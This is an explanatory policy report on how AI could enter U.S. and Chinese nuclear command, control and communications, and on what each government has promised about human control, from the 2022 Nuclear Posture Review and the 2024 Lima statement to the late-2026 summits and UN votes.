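# U.S. and Chinese self-restraint on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

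## How nuclear command works and where AI can enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to their nuclear forces. The United States and China are both modernising these systems, and strategists in both countries see uses for artificial intelligence in them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has set this limit on itself, and no treaty prevents either from lifting it.

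The order to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems, though people tend to picture one dramatic act by a head of state, as the retired U.S. Air Force general Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The U.S. architecture alone has about 250 of these systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. Software already does some of the work in that process, and AI could do much more of it without touching the final order. What counts as "the decision" therefore affects what the restraint consists of, why neither government has turned it into a treaty, and how much it lowers the risk of nuclear war.

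### Three kinds of software

Militaries have used rule-based automation, the oldest kind, for decades. An engineer writes a rule in advance and the computer applies it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give the example of a warning system that raises an alert when sensor data, such as a heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, pass a preset threshold. If the alert is false, someone can read the rule to see why the system raised it.

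In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts it until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The program can pick out patterns too faint or complex for a hand-written threshold, but it is less dependable on cases unlike its examples. This is a problem for detecting a large nuclear attack, because no recordings of one exist and developers have to train the program on test launches and simulations.

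Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and generate new text. They could summarize intelligence reports for a commander or draft a list of possible responses. But the commander could not tell from a fluent summary alone whether it had left out a report. In September 2025, Shanahan judged even the most advanced models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have since become much more capable, though that does not by itself make them transparent.

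### From detection to launch

The American chain is much better documented than the Chinese one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from public records and interviews with former officials, including General C. Robert Kehler, who once led U.S. Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces.

In a missile attack, the chain starts when infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a large rocket engine, almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the joint U.S.-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Machine learning suits the detection step well, because a classifier could distinguish a missile's signature from the ordinary background faster than an analyst could.

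Then someone has to judge whether the attack is real. Warning teams give their commanders an early assessment of how confident they are, and the system checks the warning against a second source, usually radar, that works on a different physical principle. This practice is known as dual phenomenology. The United States has large warning radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles, and they could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. AI could combine the satellite and radar data into a single estimate and help to separate warheads from decoys. Saltini and colleagues expect this to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. It could also weaken the safeguard, which works because a satellite and a radar are unlikely to produce the same error. If a single model merged their data, one error in the model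 could undermine both sources, unless officers could still look at each stream separately.

The next step is advising the president. Kehler described to Knight-Boyle a conference that starts at lower ranks and adds more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring in the president at once, perhaps before any radar had confirmed the launch. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would add their views if the president asked for them. Some of these people might be unreachable. A language model could summarise sensor reports and intelligence for participants who join late, and the first line of its summary would strongly influence them.

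The president chooses from a book of strike options that planners have prepared in advance. A military aide carries it everywhere in a briefcase called the "nuclear football". Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense to use in a hurry, so officials cut it down to something a former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also wait, or ask for an option that is not in the book. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but in a crisis they would not have time to design one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives, partly because lawyers review every plan. At this stage, AI could generate strike options and re-rank them as new intelligence arrives. The president would then have more options but less time to ask where each one came from.

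The president proves who is speaking by reading out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code does not itself launch anything. The Pentagon command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, and could transmit it within a minute. Rule-based software already helps to compose such messages once a person has decided. A newer system could find a path for the message when an enemy has jammed or destroyed some of the links, which Saltini and colleagues think humans cannot do fast enough.

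Finally, the crews check the codes in the message against codes in a locked safe, and then carry out the order. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles could launch after about 15. Nobody can call them back once launched. AI could play a modest role at this stage by diagnosing equipment faults before they matter. In principle, software could also do the crews' job. Shanahan regards automated launch authority as one of the gravest dangers, but also as a well-understood one that governments could forbid fairly easily.

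Knight-Boyle cites experts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes between the first notification and the point where the ability to respond is at risk. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". This shortage of time is the best argument for giving software more of the preparatory work, but it would also leave people little time to check what the software produced.

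Some of the information that reaches the president comes from systems outside NC3, such as ordinary surveillance aircraft, intelligence databases and office software. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI helped produce it. A government could keep AI out of NC3 and still receive a warning that a language model helped write.

### Who gives the order

The U.S. president has had sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons since a National Security Council policy of 1948, and needs no one else's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, advisers may give their views, but once the president has decided, they must transmit the order and carry it out. Officers do have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. Kehler stressed this to Knight-Boyle, and added that a president who called unexpectedly would face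 many questions. Only a few senior officers at the command centres can provide this check, because a crew in an underground bunker cannot know why an order was given.

Strategic Command builds and maintains the strike plans, and it has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a 2018 Pentagon review. Its head, Admiral Richard Correll since December 2025, also sets requirements for nuclear forces and the command system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on Strategic Command explains. He can shape the information and options the president sees but cannot veto the president's decision.

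China publishes far less about its system, so outsiders have to piece it together from military textbooks, newspapers and a few official papers. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2019) concluded that any alert or use of nuclear weapons must be authorised by both the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, which Xi chairs, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The Rocket Force, a separate service of the military, operates the land-based missiles.

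The route an order would take is uncertain. Wood, Stone and Corbett thought it would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns (2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, drawn on in Saalman, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, 2026). Cunningham described it as passing through Rocket Force headquarters and then the missile bases, possibly skipping levels. Either way, the chain is short and the top leaders control it closely.

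Specialists distinguish negative control, the assurance that nobody can use a weapon without authority, from positive control, the assurance that the weapon will work when the authorised order comes. Chinese leaders have consistently put negative control first, even when this made their nuclear force somewhat less likely to survive an attack. As of 2019, by Cunningham's account, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province, and only the top leadership could order them out. Much of the recent growth of the Chinese arsenal came later, and some units may no longer follow this practice.

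China's missile force nevertheless adopted computers. In October 1985, during a test launch, it tested a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters and send a commander's instructions to the units. By about 1998, an automated command network covered the whole force, and commanders could follow launch preparations remotely, eventually by live video. If every link failed, an officer could still carry the order by hand. China therefore has long experience of automating the delivery of orders, which is different from automating the judgement behind them.

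The U.S. arsenal is much larger than China's. The website PolicyRisk gives the United States about 3,700 warheads in its active stockpile, about 1,700 of them on deployed strategic weapons. New START, the treaty with Russia that capped deployed weapons, expired in February 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, and the number has been rising quickly. The Pentagon has called the Chinese warheads "operational", but independent estimators dispute the word because China does not keep its warheads deployed the way the United States and Russia do.

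### Launch on warning and no first use

A country that detects incoming missiles can wait for them to land or fire back while they are still in the air. Firing back before they land is called launch on warning, which U.S. writers also call launch under attack. The United States keeps this option open. The idea dates from the Cold War, when planners believed the surest way to deter a Soviet surprise attack was to convince Moscow that the United States could retaliate before Soviet warheads arrived. Missiles in silos add to the pressure to launch early, since the silos' locations are known and the missiles may not survive an attack. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina have argued that the whole structure drives a president towards launching. A president can still decline to do so. The United States also reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, in what its policy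 describes as extreme circumstances.

Under its stated policy of no first use, China promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It restated the pledge in two white papers in 2025. For most of its nuclear history, its posture matched the pledge, since it planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Such a force needs only a modest warning system, one that can confirm that a nuclear explosion has happened. From the 1970s, the Chinese military built a network to detect nuclear explosions by their seismic waves, radiation and other traces.

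That is now changing. Saalman describes a layered set of sensors, including long-range radars and early-warning satellites, and China's white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. With enough warning, China could also fire before impact, which Chinese writers call early-warning counterstrike. Chinese strategists dispute whether this would fit the pledge. One can argue that a country that fires after its enemy has fired is not going first. Others doubt that it is wise, whether or not the pledge allows it, because a false alarm would leave almost no margin for error.

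An AI classifier with a given error rate is far more dangerous when a leadership launches on warning than when it waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Launching on warning means relying wholly on sensors and the software that interprets them to judge whether an attack is under way. A leadership that waits can still be wrong about many things, but it is very unlikely to be wrong about whether the attack took place.

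### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use the term "loop" to describe the human role in an automated process. A human is in the loop when the process cannot go forward until a person acts, as when a missile crew has to turn its keys. A human is on the loop when the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes. A human is out of the loop when nobody can step in once the process is running, as with a sea mine.

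Each of these labels describes a single step, and a nuclear decision has many steps. A president who gives the order in person is in the loop at that step, even if all the evidence behind the order came from processes that officers only supervised, or did not supervise at all. The Jamestown Foundation has observed that AI can enter NC3 in numerous ways, from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting, while people remain in the decision process. "Human control over the decision" can therefore describe both a system in which analysts examine and debate the raw data and one in which a leader approves the top option on a list written by software. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, and stress and time pressure are likely to make this worse.

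### Second strike and strategic stability

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still launch its missiles if an enemy destroyed every silo and airfield on land. When both sides have forces like this, neither gains by attacking first, even in a crisis, a condition called strategic stability. If two rivals each have submarines at sea that the other cannot find, both can wait to find out whether an alarming report is true.

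AI could upset this even if it has little to do with launch orders. Shanahan describes a state that uses AI to analyse sensor data until it can reliably locate an opponent's submerged submarines or truck-mounted missiles. The opponent would begin to doubt that its forces could survive, and would have more reason to use them early. China might face this problem sooner than the United States because its force is smaller and relies on mobile launchers. In a 2018 study that Saalman summarises, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing raised this worry and noted that such technology can do harm just by making retaliation less credible, even if it does not destroy the retaliatory force. A promise to keep humans in charge of the nuclear decision does not cover software that hunts for submarines, because that software is used for surveillance rather than launch.

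## What each government has promised in statements and laws

Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to refrain from using AI to hunt for submarines. Their promises are worded differently, and the wording determines how much of the process from detection to launch each one covers. American officials have published several versions since 2021, which vary in scope and in how easily they can be undone. Chinese officials have published fewer, mostly about weapons in general.

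### The American texts

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, urged the U.S. government to declare publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners thought this was already U.S. policy. They suggested stating it in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out what its nuclear weapons are for, and wanted the government to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

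The Biden administration took the advice in its October 2022 posture review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The commission had written only about authorisation, but the review also covers steps before the decision, such as warning and advice, and steps after it, such as encoding the order and carrying it out. The review does not define "critical", so the Pentagon can decide which steps count.

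This is stricter than the American rule for other weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, designers of autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control" because many ordinary weapons leave human control once fired. A pilot who launches a homing missile has judged that the target is lawful and the shot worth taking, but the missile then steers itself. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the U.S. delegation argued that governments understand "control" in too many different ways, and that what matters is whether a weapon does what its commander intended.

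Little of that reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. Nobody can control a nuclear missile after launch either, so "control" here has to mean control of the decision and the steps around it. Those steps are few and centre on one person, and nobody can undo a mistake. The Pentagon therefore loses little by insisting on a person at each important step, except perhaps in early warning, where a few minutes matter most.

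In February 2023 the State Department tried to spread the nuclear commitment to other countries. At the first REAIM summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague, it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding practices for states to endorse. The first version asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in the same critical nuclear actions. A revised version, which several dozen states had endorsed by November 2023, dropped that passage. The rest covers military AI in general, including legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A country's endorsement of the declaration is therefore not evidence about its nuclear policy.

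In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money on an autonomous weapon that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control". A spending ban is a strong constraint because officials who violate it break the law, but the bill did not pass. It was also narrower than the posture review, since it would not have covered software that only interprets radar data.

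In October 2024, a framework accompanying President Biden's national security memorandum on AI barred agencies from several uses of AI, including taking the human out of the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. This turned the policy described in the posture review into an instruction to agencies, though a later president could change it without asking Congress.

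Congress legislated two months later, in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. The section declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it names three: the way the weapons function, the checks that a message really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". It sets no penalty and withholds no funding. The safeguards mainly concern how an order is carried out, so an AI system that summarised warning data for the president could badly distort the decision without compromising any of them.

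The broader American texts are easier to revoke. The posture review and the 2024 framework cover warning and advice, and a president can replace both without Congress. Repealing Section 1638 would take an act of Congress, but it mainly covers what happens after the president has decided. The Markey-Lieu bill would have had real force but never became law.

Strategic Command's leaders have described the policy in similar terms while making the case for more AI. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that advanced systems could inform commanders faster, but that a human decision had to stay in the loop. In March 2025, he testified to Congress that AI would speed up human decision-making and remain subordinate to human authority. These statements are not binding, but they show how the command interprets the promise. Cotton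 treated software that gets information to a decision-maker faster as compatible with a human in the loop, even though supplying that information is part of "informing" the decision.

### China's statements

China presented its first position paper on regulating military AI in December 2021, at a conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its diplomats called on states to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. They did not explain which systems were relevant. Because the convention deals with conventional weapons, delegates would have had no particular reason to think of nuclear command.

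A second Chinese paper, from 2022, suggests what Chinese diplomats meant by the absence of control. They proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and change its own behaviour as it learned. Few weapons that any military wants to buy would fit that description. If Chinese officials applied the same standard to nuclear command, a system that an officer could switch off would probably count as being under human control.

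American officials pressed Beijing for a more specific commitment. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva that month. China reportedly turned down a nuclear pledge in mid-2024.

In September China also declined to endorse the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States. The document repeats the language about human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, but it also covers many other subjects, so China's decision does not prove that it objected to the nuclear language.

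Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, and both governments published accounts of the meeting in which the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had now accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons, in a shorter form than the one in the Seoul document. (What officials have said about how this came about belongs with the reasons for restraint.)

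China has not built on the Lima sentence in its own major policy papers. In the passage on military AI in its November 2025 arms control white paper, the government returned to its 2021 formula of keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control. That formula could cover many more kinds of weapon than the Lima sentence, and would presumably include a missile that could launch itself. But it could still leave out most of nuclear command, because a warning radar or a program that recommends options to the Central Military Commission is not a weapon.

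At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

### What the Lima sentence covers

The Lima sentence and the 2022 posture review would treat the same piece of software differently, despite their similar wording. Suppose a military installs an AI filter between its early-warning satellites and its warning officers. The filter estimates the probability that each flash of heat is a missile, passes on the likely ones, and discards the rest as sunlight, fires or noise. If it reports a mass launch with 97 per cent confidence, the officers relay that figure to the leader, who decides how to respond.

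This arrangement arguably complies with the Lima sentence, because the leader made the decision and the sentence does not cover where the leader's information came from. Under the posture review, identifying an attack almost certainly counts as an action critical to informing the decision. A person would therefore have to act before the filter's report could move up the chain, for example by checking the finding against the underlying satellite data.

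Neither government has said that the Lima sentence covers AI that filters the information a leader sees, and the wording does not require that reading. "Control" could reasonably be read to include the filter, because whoever controls what a leader sees controls a good part of what the leader decides. A government that wanted to honour the spirit of the sentence might adopt that reading.

The American wording has gaps too. An officer still counts as in the loop if they confirm every report within seconds because the filter has never been wrong in an exercise. The promise also does little about signals the filter discards. These produce no report, so there may be no step at which anyone has to act, and nobody would be alerted to a real launch that the filter misclassified as a forest fire.

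The two texts also differ on what happens after a leader gives the order. If a government replaced its missile crews with software that checks the order and fires, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires. The posture review rules out this arrangement because firing is part of "executing" the decision.

A harder case is a decision that a leader makes in advance. In peacetime, a leader could order a machine to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions on the country's soil and loses contact with the capital. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to this. The leader could claim to have made the decision, only earlier than usual. Critics could answer that nobody can control a decision about an attack that has not happened yet. The Lima sentence is compatible with both positions, but the posture review requires a person at the critical steps at the time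 of the retaliation.

The published accounts of the Lima summit are not a treaty, but a public statement can occasionally bind the state that makes it. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that French leaders had bound France by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The judges asked whether France had intended to bind itself. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, later added that such a declaration must be clear and specific. France had promised to end a named activity, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without defining that control, so it would be hard to treat their statement as a legal obligation.

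### Britain, France and Russia

In mid-2022, before the Pentagon published its review, Britain and France joined the United States in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Britain had already stated in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

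A general or a duty officer could meet the joint text's requirement for human control. British ministers went further by promising "political control", meaning that elected leaders would stay in charge of the weapons.

Russia has not joined these statements. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, takes note of the affirmation China and the United States made in Lima and the policy France and Britain share. It cites no Russian declaration and urges nuclear-armed states that have not published such a policy to do so.

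| State | Published wording on nuclear weapons | Vote on the resolution in committee, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for critical actions before and after the decision (2022); human control over the decision (2024) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) | Not against; apparently abstained |
| Britain | Human political control at all times; human control and involvement in critical actions (both 2022) | Against |
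| France | Human control and involvement in critical actions (2022) | Against |
| Russia | No declaration cited in the resolution | Against |

### The votes at the United Nations

The last column of the table shows that three states voted against a resolution in favour of human control even though they had promised it. Mexico drafted the text and began consultations on it in July 2025. It reached the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that October. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the eight opponents: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

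The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the eight states that voted against it in committee, so it presumably abstained in that vote.

In the resolution, the General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that incorporate AI, though it cannot bind its members on a matter like this. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to ensure that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other countries about these measures, as far as national security allows.

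The Assembly asked for more than any of the nuclear-armed states had promised. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Franco-British wording covers critical actions, but the Assembly asked for human control over the systems as a whole. It also asked governments to explain how they put their promises into practice, and none of the published declarations includes such an explanation. These differences may account for some of the votes against the resolution.

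The states' own explanations vary in completeness. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the debate on 30 October, includes Russia's in full. The Russian delegate objected to separating AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, and wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss these sensitive matters mainly among themselves. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, and that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to many interpretations.

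The point about definitions is fair, and it applies to the Lima sentence as much as to Mexico's resolution, but that does not mean states should vote no. Switzerland had a similar complaint and voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the transcript for 3 November. Its delegate regretted that the resolution did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about follow-up. The Swiss also abstained on a paragraph about technical failures because it mixed faults peculiar to AI with risks common to any digital system, such as intrusion. They thought the paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

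Japan abstained and spoke of the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Australia voted yes but also wanted more in the text on how AI could reduce nuclear risk. Egypt voted yes too, but thought Mexico had weakened the text too much in trying to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still did not support it.

The United States referred the committee to a joint statement on several nuclear resolutions that France had delivered for the three Western nuclear powers. In its own speech, the U.S. delegation argued that nuclear disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It blamed China and Russia, which it said had refused to engage in meaningful arms control.

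In the debate on 30 October, China's delegate explained why China opposed a different resolution, from Japan. He said that countries with smaller arsenals and different policies may reasonably disclose less about their nuclear forces, and that each should choose its own measures voluntarily. A government with that view has little reason to welcome the call in Mexico's text to publish how its command system works.

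Washington had also become more hostile to UN discussion of military AI in general. In 2024 it voted for a broader resolution on the subject, which the committee approved by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. In 2025 the United States joined them in opposition, as did Israel and Burundi. Klare reports that the American delegation warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection was to the broader resolution and should not be taken as the American reason for opposing the nuclear one. Still, the vote is consistent with the administration's preference for dealing with China directly rather than through the UN.

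The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. At a conference in early December 2026, the 75 countries that are parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and so have renounced such weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report.

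### The summits of late 2026

On 25 September 2026, after Xi had visited the United States, the Trump administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The next exchange was due by November. The announcement included no new promise about nuclear command.

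The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, this time with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official text of 19 November, has only four points. The first three are about UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

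The declaration does not mention artificial intelligence. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, long before the current worry about AI, and the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022.

The promised dialogue could be a place to discuss AI in nuclear command. It would include Russia, which has so far stayed out of the other commitments, and would suit Russia's stated preference for talks among nuclear-armed states. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* notes that the leaders set no timetable. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but also wanted action on disarmament.

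Trump had also met Xi separately, and told NBC that they had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were a good thing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC a much more definite account the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He summarized this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

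If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more than the Lima sentence. It would apply to an invasion or a large air campaign, and any use of nuclear weapons would surely count as a major military operation. But its requirement is weaker, because a human is "involved" in an operation if an officer watches a screen while software picks the targets, and most people would hesitate to call that control. Bessent also referred to both "any" military decision and "major" operations in a single interview. The difference matters because an army makes thousands of small decisions a day, and a rule about major operations would cover almost none of them.

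In Lima both governments published the sentence, so anyone can compare the two versions. The Shenzhen understanding was described on television by a finance minister, who was recounting what two other people had agreed in a private meeting, and Trump's own description was vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained publicly how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until there is a text, the understanding is better evidence of what the Trump administration wanted to announce than of what China accepted.

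Outsiders could not tell from even a carefully worded joint text how each government uses AI in practice. For example, engineers could raise the threshold on a warning filter so that officers see half as many alerts. The officers would then know less about what the sensors had detected and depend more on the software. Either government could make this change without revising its published policy, and people outside the system would probably not notice.

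The lack of a promise is also weak evidence of what a government will do. Its leaders may keep people in charge of nuclear weapons simply because they fear losing control of them. China's leaders tightly controlled their warheads long before anyone asked them for a commitment on AI.

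## What the two militaries are building

Commercial satellites can photograph a new missile silo or warning radar, but not the software that interprets the radar's signals. Outsiders therefore know much more about the hardware of both nuclear forces than about where either force uses AI. To check whether the two countries are keeping their promises of restraint, they have to rely on testimony, contract notices, technical papers and press reports. These sources reveal more about what a military wants or has bought than about what its warning officers use.

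### Open sources and their limits

Saalman's February 2026 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is a rare attempt to collect this material country by country. She began with official papers from China, India and the United States, then used technical journals, company websites and the press to fill the gaps. She sorted the results by what AI does in each system, such as guiding a missile, predicting when a part will fail, or merging data from several sensors.

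Saalman's survey uses only public sources, so it cannot cover secret programmes. The American government also publishes far more than the Chinese government about how AI relates to its nuclear forces, so a longer list of American projects does not show that the United States uses more AI. Many entries describe only possible uses of AI. Saalman writes, for example, that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the aim of China's DF-26 missile against moving ships, and that the H-6N bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion". She acknowledges that the exact role of AI in a system is not always clear.

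Chinese technical papers show what Chinese researchers study, which may not be what China is building. These researchers draw heavily on Western publications and write at length about American systems, so a Chinese paper on AI in nuclear command may describe what they believe U.S. Strategic Command is doing.

Claims about how the two militaries use AI fall into three grades. A use is officially confirmed if the government that owns the system has announced it. It is reported if a journalist, an outside expert or another government describes it. It is inferred if an analyst deduces it from technical papers or from what the system would need to work. Most of what the Pentagon publishes about Chinese forces is only reported, because China has not confirmed it. A contract notice is good evidence that a unit ordered a product, but any link to nuclear forces usually has to be inferred.

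### Detecting an attack

China has invested heavily in early warning. Its government has confirmed this only in outline, in the November 2025 white paper. The details come from the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Pentagon believes that China launched two more Huoyan-1 early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They probably carry infrared sensors, and they are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region all day. The official name of the series means "communications technology test", so the Pentagon has had to deduce the satellites' purpose.

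These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then detect the missile from thousands of kilometres away, so operators can check the satellite warning against a second kind of sensor, as American warning officers do.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, so an alert after four minutes would leave about 26. In that time, officers would have to confirm the attack and reach the top leaders, who would have to decide, and the order would have to travel to the silos. A missile fired from a submarine closer to China would leave much less time.

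The Pentagon links the satellites and radars to early-warning counterstrike, the Chinese version of launch on warning. It assesses that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it and training for it through the rest of the decade. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. An early-warning counterstrike would require such rapid launches. China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos across three fields with DF-31-class missiles, which use solid fuel and so do not need fuelling before launch. The December launches suggest that crews can fire missiles quickly, but they are not evidence that the leadership could complete the steps before launch in time.

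The warheads would also have to be on the missiles, and China has traditionally kept them apart. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, still put China's total at about 600 warheads. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026), SIPRI counts only about 34 on missiles or at bomber bases. If both SIPRI and the Pentagon are right, at most about a third of the missiles in those silos carry warheads in peacetime, and China could fire the rest on warning only if it had fitted their warheads earlier in a crisis. Xi has also fired two commanders of the Rocket Force in an anticorruption campaign, which the Pentagon thinks may be making China's leaders doubt the force's readiness. Such doubts would give them another reason to keep warheads off the missiles.

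The Pentagon qualifies the 90-second figure with "reportedly" and most of its other claims here with "probably." The nuclear section of its 2025 report is shorter than in earlier editions. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the Pentagon now focuses on new information instead of repeating older findings, so a capability missing from the 2025 edition may still exist. That edition covers developments only up to early 2025, and El Cronista still described it as the latest in November 2026.

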